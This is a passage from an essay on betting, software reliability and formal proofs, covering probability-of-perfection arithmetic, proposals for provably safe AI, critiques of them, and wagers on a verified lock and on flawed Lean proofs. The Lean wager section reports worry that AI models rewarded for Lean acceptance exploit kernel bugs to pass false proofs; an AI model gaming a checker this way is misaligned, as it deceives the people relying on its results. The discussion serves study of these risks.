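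If both systems were ordinary software that each failed once in 1,000 demands, it would be wrong to multiply the figures to get one joint failure in a million. Some demands are harder than others, and a demand that makes one program fail is more likely to make the other fail. Suppose one demand in 100 is hard, and each program fails on a tenth of the hard demands and on no others. Each program then fails on one demand in 1,000. Even if their failures on hard demands are independent, both fail on one demand in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as one in a million.

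Multiplication does work if one of the two channels, as engineers call them, may be perfect. Let A be the ordinary channel and B the simple one. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a probability of 0.01 of being imperfect, then

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect) = 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵.

Whether B is imperfect is a fact about its design and is the same on every demand. It therefore gives no information about whether the present demand is one on which A is likely to fail, so the two probabilities can be multiplied. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

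However, this argument treats the two probabilities as known, while a real assessor has only beliefs about them, and those beliefs can depend on each other. If A fails in a test, the assessor may suspect that the designers misunderstood the requirements, which would make B less likely to be perfect. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues also treat this dependence as a problem that the bound does not solve.

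Littlewood and Rushby account for faults that the channels share, such as a faulty sensor or a misunderstood requirement, by giving them a separate probability C and assuming that such a fault always makes the system fail. The bound becomes roughly C + 10⁻⁵. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, which doubles the bound to 2 × 10⁻⁵. They think assessors would find it hard to justify a smaller value, and British nuclear guidance recommends the same limit for faults common to several channels.

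They also describe a method by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo that doesn't assume independent beliefs. If an assessor is 95% confident that A's failure probability is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻⁴, the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. The doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, as they did for the three links. A bettor should be careful with this result, because their average probability of failure could still be much larger than 10⁻⁸. If the remaining 15% of their credence were on a failure probability of 10⁻³, the average would be about 0.00015.

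Littlewood and Rushby give an example of how a shared fault can defeat two channels. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks that supplied them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had two computers for moving fuel between tanks, and the one that appeared healthier sent the commands. On this flight, a fault in that computer kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system suppressed its alarms unless both computers had failed. Both the pumping and the alarm failed because the system treated the faulty computer as healthy.

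For the braking car, channel A could be a large unverified network and channel B a simple emergency-braking rule with a proof. Suppose the network misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the rule has a probability of 0.01 of being imperfect. The product is again 10⁻⁵, even though nobody has proved anything about the network. But if both channels use the same distance sensor, and that sensor seriously overstates the gap on one approach in 10,000, then C is at least 10⁻⁴ and makes up most of the total. The best improvement would be a second sensor of a different type. Either channel can also make the car brake for no reason. Littlewood and Rushby calculate the risk from such unnecessary actions separately, and for a car it includes rear-end collisions.

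### Learning from operation without failures

A probability of perfection should rise as a component keeps working. Suppose an assessor starts with a credence of 0.9 that a braking controller is perfect, and thinks that if it isn't, it fails on one demand in 1,000. It then handles 3,000 independent demands without a failure. A perfect controller was certain to do this, while an imperfect one had a probability of 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0497. By Bayes' theorem,

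P(perfect | no failures) = 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.0497) ≈ 0.9945.

The probability that the controller is imperfect has fallen from 0.1 to about 0.0055. A single failure would have raised it to 1.

This result depends heavily on the failure rate assumed for an imperfect controller. If the assumed rate is one failure in 100,000 demands, 3,000 successes are almost no evidence of perfection, and its probability rises only to 0.903. If the assumed rate is one in ten, the same 3,000 successes make perfection practically certain. As Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) point out in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, a more pessimistic assumption about the imperfect controller therefore leads to more confidence in perfection. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when a system has had few or no failures, this sensitivity makes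 it dangerous to draw conclusions from a fully specified starting distribution.

Conservative Bayesian inference was developed to deal with this. The assessor states only what the evidence justifies, for example 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻³. Infinitely many prior distributions fit such a statement. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, the method finds the one that gives the most pessimistic prediction after accounting for the data.

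Strigini and Povyakalo solve the case in which the assessor states only a probability of perfection. They prove that the worst distribution puts all the remaining probability on a single failure rate q. After t demands without a failure, the probability of surviving another s demands is

(P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(t+s)) / (P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^t),

where P is the initial probability of perfection. The assessor then uses whichever q makes this smallest. It is never very large, because such a controller would already have failed, or very small, because such a controller would probably survive the next demands too. For P = 0.9 and t = 3,000, the formula gives the following results.

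| Bet that the controller won't fail in | Worst-case probability of failure | Odds it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The next demand | 0.000013 | 76,000 to 1 |
| The next 3,000 demands | 0.026 | 37 to 1 |
| Any number of demands | 0.1 | 9 to 1 |

For the same controller with the same record, the justified odds vary greatly with how long the bet lasts. The figure in the last row is no better than the assessor's initial credence, because 3,000 successes can't rule out a fault so rare that it would take millions of demands to appear. Each row also uses a different worst case, so the assessor can't use q from one row in another. For the same reason, Strigini and Povyakalo warn against treating a probability of perfection calculated from one of these worst cases as conservative. The figure of 0.9945 isn't conservative either, since it depends on the assumed rate of 10⁻³.

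### What testing can't reach

Without some initial credence in perfection, testing supports only modest claims. A system that fails on one demand in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of surviving 3,000 demands, so 3,000 successes give 95% confidence that the failure rate is lower than one in 1,000. The number of successes needed for 95% confidence is about three divided by the failure rate. Statistical testing of this kind eventually demonstrated that Sizewell B's primary system met its target of one failure in 1,000 demands.

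Aviation authorities want some failures to be rarer than one per billion flight hours. By the same rule, showing this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. In *The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded that statistical methods can't establish failure rates this low for either ordinary or fault-tolerant software. Littlewood and Strigini agree, and don't expect better statistical methods to change this.

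A proof can help here because it is evidence that the failure rate is exactly zero. If an assessor without a proof starts by treating all failure rates per hour as equally likely, then after any number of hours without a failure, the probability of going the same number of hours again without one is only 1/2. If the assessor instead starts with a credence of 0.9 that the failure rate is zero, that probability is at least 0.97 even in the worst case.

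Strigini and Povyakalo note that 90% confidence in the absence of catastrophic faults would satisfy the aviation rule that nobody should expect such a failure in the lifetime of an aircraft type. They doubt that anyone would accept that confidence alone. If there were a 10% chance of faults that caused a catastrophe on one flight in 100, the early passengers would face an unacceptable risk. A few thousand tests can exclude a failure rate that high, so a proof and those tests may together support a claim that neither could support alone.

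The records also have to contain the right details. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to let a self-driving car continue or to intervene. In their invented example, it makes four mistakes in 50,000 decisions: two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log records only the number of mistakes, the assessor can't rule out that all four were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that conclusions from such a log can be dangerously optimistic even if the assessor tries to be conservative.

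Successful interventions are also hard to score. If the monitor makes the car brake and there is no crash, the record doesn't show whether it would have crashed otherwise. Analysts have to simulate what the car would have done, which introduces another model that may be wrong.

### Whether the inputs are only guesses

The obvious objection to these calculations is that they turn invented numbers into precise-looking odds, and supporters of the calculations largely concede that the numbers are weak. Strigini and Povyakalo observe that people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert on critical software sees few products and rarely learns their true failure rates. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience assessing probabilities of imperfection. They consider values between 10⁻² and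 10⁻⁴ credible, but the choice of value within this range can alone change the odds by a factor of 100.

One way to estimate the probability is from the history of similar products. If a team has verified 100 controllers with the same tools and later found a fault in one of them, 0.01 is a reasonable starting estimate of the probability that the next one has a fault. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) develops a method based on such experience. But the other 99 controllers may have faults that nobody has found yet, and the new one may differ from them in some important way. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) proposes an experiment to test the theory that following a standard justifies confidence that software has no faults, and that this confidence justifies predicting that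 it won't fail.

The figures may also not carry over to a new setting. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) define perfection for a specific operating environment. A probability of perfection still holds if the frequency of each kind of demand changes, but not if new kinds of demand occur. For example, a controller that was perfect in a dry city could fail in a snowy one.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0, a framework for arguing that a system is safe, addresses the objection by making the reasons behind each number explicit. According to Salako and Muhammad, it requires rigorous arguments that assessors keep up to date, with probabilities for the evidence and an explicit treatment of "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false. For the claim that the car receives the true gap, one defeater is that a shiny surface may deflect the laser. The manufacturer could address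 this by testing on shiny surfaces or adding a second type of sensor. Any remaining doubt becomes part of the 0.01 for the environment.

The 0.01 is still a judgement rather than a measurement, but a critic who thinks it is too low can now name a missing defeater or challenge the tests. Refusing to give a number wouldn't avoid the judgement, since anyone who lets the car onto the road has decided that the risk is low enough.

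No list of defeaters can include a problem that nobody has thought of. British assessors commonly allow for such problems with a claim limit, and don't accept a claimed failure probability below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system, however good the evidence. A bettor who applied the same rule to the braking car would never offer more than about 10,000 or 100,000 to 1 against a failure, even with a flawless proof.

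## Wagers on formal guarantees and the dispute behind them

In 2024, an argument about whether proofs could make powerful AI safe led to a bet of $10,000 against $1,000 on a mechanical lock. In 2026, two people who work on formal methods bet $256 on whether experts would fail to catch a flawed proof in Lean. The stakes were small and the odds far short of a million to one, but to make these bets, people had to say exactly what they thought a formal guarantee would achieve.

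### Two proposals for guaranteed safety

The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro take the most ambitious position in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argue that proof is humanity's best way to control AI systems more intelligent than people, because even a superintelligent system "can't do what's provably impossible". They want AI to discover useful algorithms and then rewrite them as proof-carrying code, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. Hardware everywhere would run powerful programs only with such a proof.

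Tegmark and Omohundro consider the inner workings of neural networks too messy to verify, so the deployed programs would generally not be neural networks. A learned controller would be a source of ideas for a conventional program, and the proof would cover that program. They don't expect this to make the system slower, because they think the strength of neural networks is in learning, not execution.

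Tegmark and Omohundro distinguish a world that merely turns out to be safe from one in which people are extremely confident that it is, and they think only explicit proofs can provide that confidence. In their example, terrorists try to use AI to design and spread a virus. Provably safe infrastructure would stop them at every stage, because DNA synthesis machines would not operate and drones would not fly without a proof of safety.

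*Provably safe systems* argues that proving systems safe is probably the only way to avoid an existential catastrophe. By Gödel's completeness theorem, anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find that way.

This reasoning is sound for a completely described finite machine, but it concerns proofs that exist, whether or not anyone can find them. A kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, so a proof that checked them one by one would be too long to write down. A program without a known proof may therefore still be safe. The argument also covers only what the axioms describe, and for the braking car they would have to describe the road as well.

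The paper calls mathematical proof the only source of "absolutely trustable information", but its list of open problems includes how to bound the error from treating a physical system as a computation. Until someone solves that problem, a proof can't justify absolute trust in the hardware.

Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote a more cautious proposal with 15 others, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). It describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification in that model. For the braking car, the equations of motion and the disturbance set W are the world model, and "never hit the obstacle" is the specification.

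The guarantee can allow some probability of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which provides no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, where people can read and check the proof themselves. Level 9 covers any sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including zero, though they specify that such a bound is zero "relative to the world model".

They also explain how doubt about the model affects the guarantee. Suppose a controller is provably safe for n steps, and the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step. The probability that the controller is safe in the real world is then at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the braking car makes ten decisions a second and ε is one in a million, an hour of driving has 36,000 steps and the probability of safety is at least about 0.965, which supports odds of about 27 to 1 in favor of safety. After ten hours, the lower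 bound falls to about 0.70.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would itself need accurate models, so if such an AI is possible, good enough models must be too. Their first reply is convincing. The second is weaker because an attacker needs a model accurate enough for only one plan to work, while a safety guarantee has to cover every plan.

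### Dickson's critique and Omohundro's reply

In August 2024, Andrew Dickson published a critique of both proposals. He argued that nobody would soon obtain strong guarantees about AI systems in the physical world, because proofs apply to symbols and the most worrying threats involve things nobody can model precisely.

One of his examples was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to verify the design of its landing computer, but the proof didn't cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, according to one analysis. If proofs removed all of the software risk, a mission with a 50% chance of failing would still have about a 40% chance of failing.

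Biology is much harder to model. Dickson argued that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require predicting what it does in a human body over several years. In 2022, an advanced simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson also pointed out that a buyer with a valid proof about a DNA synthesis machine would struggle to confirm that the physical machine matched the one in the proof.

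Omohundro replied that he agreed with most of the specific points but not with the conclusion. He argued that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify, so they don't have to verify existing ones. For DNA synthesis, he proposed a much simpler property than harmlessness. The machine would make only sequences digitally signed by a regulator, and it would erase its cryptographic keys if anyone tampered with it.

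This is far more feasible than simulating a human body, but it guarantees something different. If the regulator signs a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will make it, and the theorem will still be true. Omohundro's answer makes the proof easier by leaving the hardest judgement, whether a sequence is dangerous, to people.

He also objected to Dickson's claim that guarantees about the physical world could only be rough and short-lived. There are about five million bridges, many of which have stood for centuries, and engineers build new ones with confidence by following precise rules. Dalrymple and colleagues cite supporting figures showing that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Even so, a failure rate of 0.4% justifies odds of only about 250 to 1 on a bridge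 surviving the next ten years.

Another participant in the debate was not persuaded by the bridge example, arguing that the design rules work for engineers who want a bridge to stand, but that someone who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and exploit whatever the rules left out. Omohundro accepted that current engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, but he saw this as a reason to use more formal methods.

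They also discussed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed in 2024 after a ship lost power and hit one of its piers. Omohundro wrote that people can't prevent physical failures in general, but can put accurate bounds on their probability and limit the damage. This position is much closer to that of Dalrymple and colleagues than to the one in his earlier paper with Tegmark.

Some readers thought that Dickson had attacked an exaggerated version of guaranteed safe AI, since the proposal allows failure probabilities above zero. Dickson answered that the probability would have to be very close to zero to be useful against an adversary. He considered a 1% failure rate of little interest for a machine that could make a pandemic virus. He was right that a single failure could be catastrophic, but reducing the probability of a disaster from 10% to 1% would still be valuable, even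 if nobody could call the result guaranteed.

Another offer to bet in the debate concerned physics. Omohundro had relied on the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that known physical laws fully describe everything in ordinary human experience. One participant was willing to bet at "pretty high odds" that some common experience depends on physics nobody yet understands, and would have conceded if most physicists disagreed. Even if Carroll's side had won, that would have helped the case for proofs only a little, because nobody can calculate from those laws how a car or a virus will behave.

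### The lock wager

Zac Hatfield-Dodds accepts that proofs are valuable but thinks their supporters claim too much. He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests programs by searching for inputs that break a stated property. He declined an invitation to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, although he supports research on the approach as part of a varied portfolio. In his view, safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and institutions around the technology, so a proof about one component can't guarantee it.

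His talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* describes four levels: the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. Errors can enter between any two. He argues that a world model doesn't remove the gap between implementation and reality, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong.

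The bet began with a list of 14 projects that Goldhaber and Omohundro suggested in *Provably Safe AI*. One was to design a mechanical lock and prove that nobody could pick it. In the comments, Hatfield-Dodds called this "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". He predicted that nobody would try, or that the project would fail in design, in manufacture or because someone picked the lock. He offered to risk up to $10,000 at odds of up to 10 to 1. He made the same offer against another project, a library of machine-learning methods with proved bounds on their behaviour.

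Omohundro declined, saying that he wasn't into betting and was claiming only that the projects should happen, not that they would. His co-author Ben Goldhaber accepted the bet on the lock, and the two bettors agreed on these terms.

| Outcome | Hatfield-Dodds | Goldhaber |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2026, there is no suitable verified design, or fewer than three matching locks exist | Wins $1,000 | Loses $1,000 |
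| Someone picks the lock by the end of 2027 | Wins $1,000 | Loses $1,000 |
| Credible experts try to pick it and fail by the end of 2027 | Loses $10,000 | Wins $10,000 |
| It is unclear whether anyone made the locks, or no credible expert tries | Gives $5,000 to charity | Gives $500 to charity |

The design has to allow at least 1,000 different keys that are all secure against picking, and attackers must be able to study the lock beforehand. Goldhaber questioned the requirement for three locks, arguing that even one prototype would be an important experiment. Hatfield-Dodds answered that an attacker might damage the only copy before the test ended, and Goldhaber agreed. They chose as arbiter a member of the team behind the forum LessWrong, who planned to follow the team's majority vote.

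They left the word "pick" undefined. One commenter asked whether it would include using a purpose-built device that opened the lock in a way no locksmith had thought of, and assumed it would, unless the device was something like a robot arm that took the key from Hatfield-Dodds's pocket. Another commenter argued against settling the definition in advance, because finding an adequate one was a large part of the project's task. This commenter thought the arbiter should decide afterwards whether the definition used in the proof was good enough.

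It was sensible to start the bet without a precise definition, because one would have solved part of the problem for the designers. But this also means that the result could depend on a vote about the specification, even if everyone agrees that the proof is valid. For example, someone with 1,000 blank keys could cut every possible key for a lock with exactly 1,000 combinations. Trying them all, at ten seconds each, would take less than three hours. The agreed terms don't establish whether that counts as picking the lock.

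Omohundro answered that any security claim is relative to a class of attackers, and that the most secure infrastructure should withstand every attacker who obeys the laws of physics. He also suggested a better lock design. In an ordinary lock, the key has to lift several pins to the right heights. A skilled picker can feel when each pin is in place, and so can solve the pins one at a time. With five pins and ten possible heights for each, this takes at most 50 attempts, compared with 100,000 to try every combination. Omohundro would separate the part that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that a picker would learn nothing from a partly correct key.

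The odds put a limit on Hatfield-Dodds's credence. Let s be the probability that the lock survives expert attack, and n the probability of the charity outcome. If he values the bet only by the money he keeps, it has a non-negative expected value when

1,000(1 − s − n) ≥ 10,000s + 5,000n, that is, when 11s + 6n ≤ 1.

So s can't exceed 1/11, which means his credence that the project won't succeed must be at least 10/11, or about 0.91. His credence that he will collect the money could be lower. If he thought success impossible but the charity outcome fairly likely, a credence of 5/6 in winning would be enough. Goldhaber's side is worth taking if his credence in success is about 1/11 or more, so he didn't need to think the lock would probably work.

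These figures apply to the whole project, including whether anyone attempts it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance of a serious attempt, a 50% chance that it produces a verified design, an 80% chance that someone then makes three locks, and a 70% chance that those locks withstand the experts. The probability of success is

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.084,

which is below 1/11. This person could bet alongside Hatfield-Dodds while thinking that a lock with a proof would probably be secure. Hatfield-Dodds had said that he was willing to discuss making the bet conditional on a registered attempt. That would have measured confidence in the approach more directly, but the final terms don't include such a condition.

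They confirmed that Hatfield-Dodds would stake $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000. In a later comment, Goldhaber wrote that his estimate of the probability of success had fallen below 10%. He had expected at least one relevant project to start within the previous six months, and none had. He didn't concede, because he was unsure how much AI alone might speed up the work. At a probability just below 10%, he would still expect to make money on the bet, but at 5% he would expect to lose about $450.

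The first deadline is the end of December 2026. Unless someone has produced a verified design and three locks by then, Hatfield-Dodds will win without anyone having tried to pick a lock. That would be good evidence that he judged the pace of the work correctly, but almost no evidence about how far to trust a finished proof.

### The Lean wager

The bettors in the 2026 wager, Max and Thomas, were responding to the kernel bugs of that summer. Max has researched and used formal methods for about eight years. Thomas works at the Mathlib Initiative on metaprograms, which can inspect and change how Lean processes other code. Max bet that within a year, someone would publish an AI-generated Lean proof that met the following conditions:

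- it claims a significant result, or attracts similar attention, and passes Lean's comparator tool,
- at least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining and discussing it,
- it turns out to be flawed, because it exploits a fault in Lean or because its formal statement is subtly wrong, and
- people take at least 48 hours to discover the flaw.

Thomas bet that this wouldn't happen. The loser will give $256 to a charity of the winner's choice.

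Both expect people and AI models to find more soundness bugs in Lean, and both expect some models to cheat. They disagree about how quickly experts would notice. Max mainly worries that companies train models by rewarding them whenever Lean accepts a proof, which also rewards any trick that makes Lean accept a false one. He wasn't sure whether OpenAI had found all the bugs it reported by looking for them, or whether its models had exploited some during training. He conceded that anyone who reviewed the false Collatz proof could find the cheat, but he expected later cheats to be subtler.

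Thomas argued that a false proof has to look normal however it is inspected, which is much harder than getting it past the kernel. If someone rewrites the malformed definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Experts can apply this test automatically to every definition in a suspicious proof. They can also work from an inert export, as the people who checked the Riemann proof did.

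He was more worried about the size of proofs. A short exploit in a short proof would be easy to find, but AI models can write 100 million lines, and experts might not find the important one in 48 hours. The 17-million-line Riemann proof makes this a realistic concern. If someone found a flaw in that proof now, Max would probably win, provided it passes comparator and counts as AI-generated. On the other side, Thomas had hoped someone would build a verified kernel for Lean, and con-leche has since provided one.

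Because the stakes are equal, the wager implies only that Max's credence in such a proof is at least 0.5 and Thomas's is at most 0.5. They could have made the same bet with credences of 0.51 and 0.49. Even this inference is uncertain, since they said they published the wager to draw attention to the problem, which could be worth more to them than $256.

The conditions also leave out the worst case, in which a false proof appears and nobody discovers the flaw within the year. Thomas wins if that happens. A person could therefore bet on his side either because they trusted the experts to find flaws quickly or because they expected the experts to miss them. Any bet on hidden faults has this problem, because only the faults that people find can settle it.

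### Rewards for finding faults

Some programmers offer to pay anyone who finds an error in their work. The best-known is the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who pays $2.56 for each error in his books. For his typesetting program TeX, the reward started at the same amount and doubled every year until it reached $327.68. Knuth never claimed that his work was free of errors, and he thought a program could have bugs even after he had proved it correct. In 1977, he warned a colleague about possible bugs in a program because he had "only proved it correct, not tried it".

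In 1997, Daniel J. Bernstein offered $500 to the first person to publish a verifiable security hole in qmail, his program for handling email. He had no formal proof that qmail was secure, but he had designed it with great care. In 2005, Georgi Guninski reported that qmail could miscalculate the size of very large blocks of data on 64-bit computers with enough memory. Bernstein rejected the claim, saying that nobody gave gigabytes of memory to each process that received mail.

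Bernstein's defence relied on an assumption about the environment qmail ran in, and that assumption later failed. In 2020, the security company Qualys showed that another part of qmail had the same fault and usually ran without a memory limit, so an attacker could use the fault to take control of a computer over the internet. Guninski might have received the money if the terms of the offer had stated the assumed amount of memory. Bernstein did pay $1,000 to Matthew Dempsky, who found a security hole in Bernstein's program djbdns in 2009.

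The terms would matter just as much for a reward on verified code. Suppose the developers of lean-zip, the verified compression library, had offered a prize for any file that contradicted their main theorem. Nothing found in 19 hours of testing would have qualified. If the prize had been for any file that crashed the program, it would have been payable for either of the two faults those tests found. A buyer would learn more from the second offer, because it would show confidence in the running program rather than in the theorem.

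A reward differs from an ordinary bet because the person who offers it can lose money but has no stake to win. On the betting account of credence, someone should offer a reward in return for nothing only if they are certain that they won't have to pay it. In practice, programmers who offer rewards gain reputation, free testing and early warning of faults, so even someone who expects to pay may find the offer worthwhile.

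An unclaimed reward is also weaker evidence that there is nothing to find than it looks. If a thorough search costs $10,000 in labour, a $500 prize doesn't pay for it, even if the searcher is certain to succeed. A $1 million prize would make the same search worthwhile for anyone who thought they had more than a 1% chance of finding something. As AI makes searching cheaper, even small prizes will attract serious attempts, and a prize that stays unclaimed for a long time will become better evidence.

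### Practical limits of betting on violations

Long odds require deposits that are large relative to the winnings. If Hatfield-Dodds had set aside his $10,000 for two years instead of promising to pay, he would have given up about $816 in interest at 4% a year, most of the $1,000 he could win. At a million to one, someone who wants to win a dollar has to set aside a million, which would earn about $110 a day. Even if they were completely certain that the braking car was safe and the bet was settled the same day, they would lose more in interest than they won.

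Without a deposit, the other side has to trust the bettor's promise to pay. Few people could pay a million dollars if they lost, and those who couldn't would not be risking that amount. An offer to bet at a million to one is therefore either expensive to back with a deposit or not fully credible, whatever the person believes. So bets can distinguish a credence of 0.5 from 0.9 fairly well, but they are nearly useless for distinguishing 0.999999 from 1.

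Bettors may also be able to cause the result they bet on. Goldhaber could have started a lock project himself, and the bet would then have worked as a $10,000 prize for a secure lock, which both sides would have welcomed. Max could deliberately try to make a false proof with AI's help, since the wager doesn't require the cheating to be spontaneous. The $256 stake is hardly a motive, but a large bet on a car crash would reward a bettor who caused one by pouring oil on the road. An honest market in violations would therefore need stakes too small to tempt anyone, and such small bets are poor evidence of extreme credences.

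The guarantees that matter most to Tegmark and Omohundro are the hardest to bet on. Suppose one person is sure that a proof will prevent an AI catastrophe and another doubts it. If a catastrophe kills them both, the doubter can't collect. The confident person can therefore offer odds of a million to one without risking anything the catastrophe wouldn't destroy anyway.

One solution is for the confident person to pay first, for example by giving the doubter $1,000 today in return for $1,500 in ten years if there has been no catastrophe. Ignoring interest, the doubter gains on average if their credence in a catastrophe is above 1/3. This works for large disagreements. But for someone whose credence in a catastrophe is one in a million, the fair repayment would be $1,000.001, and the extra tenth of a cent would be too small to distinguish from interest and compensation for the risk that the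 doubter never pays.
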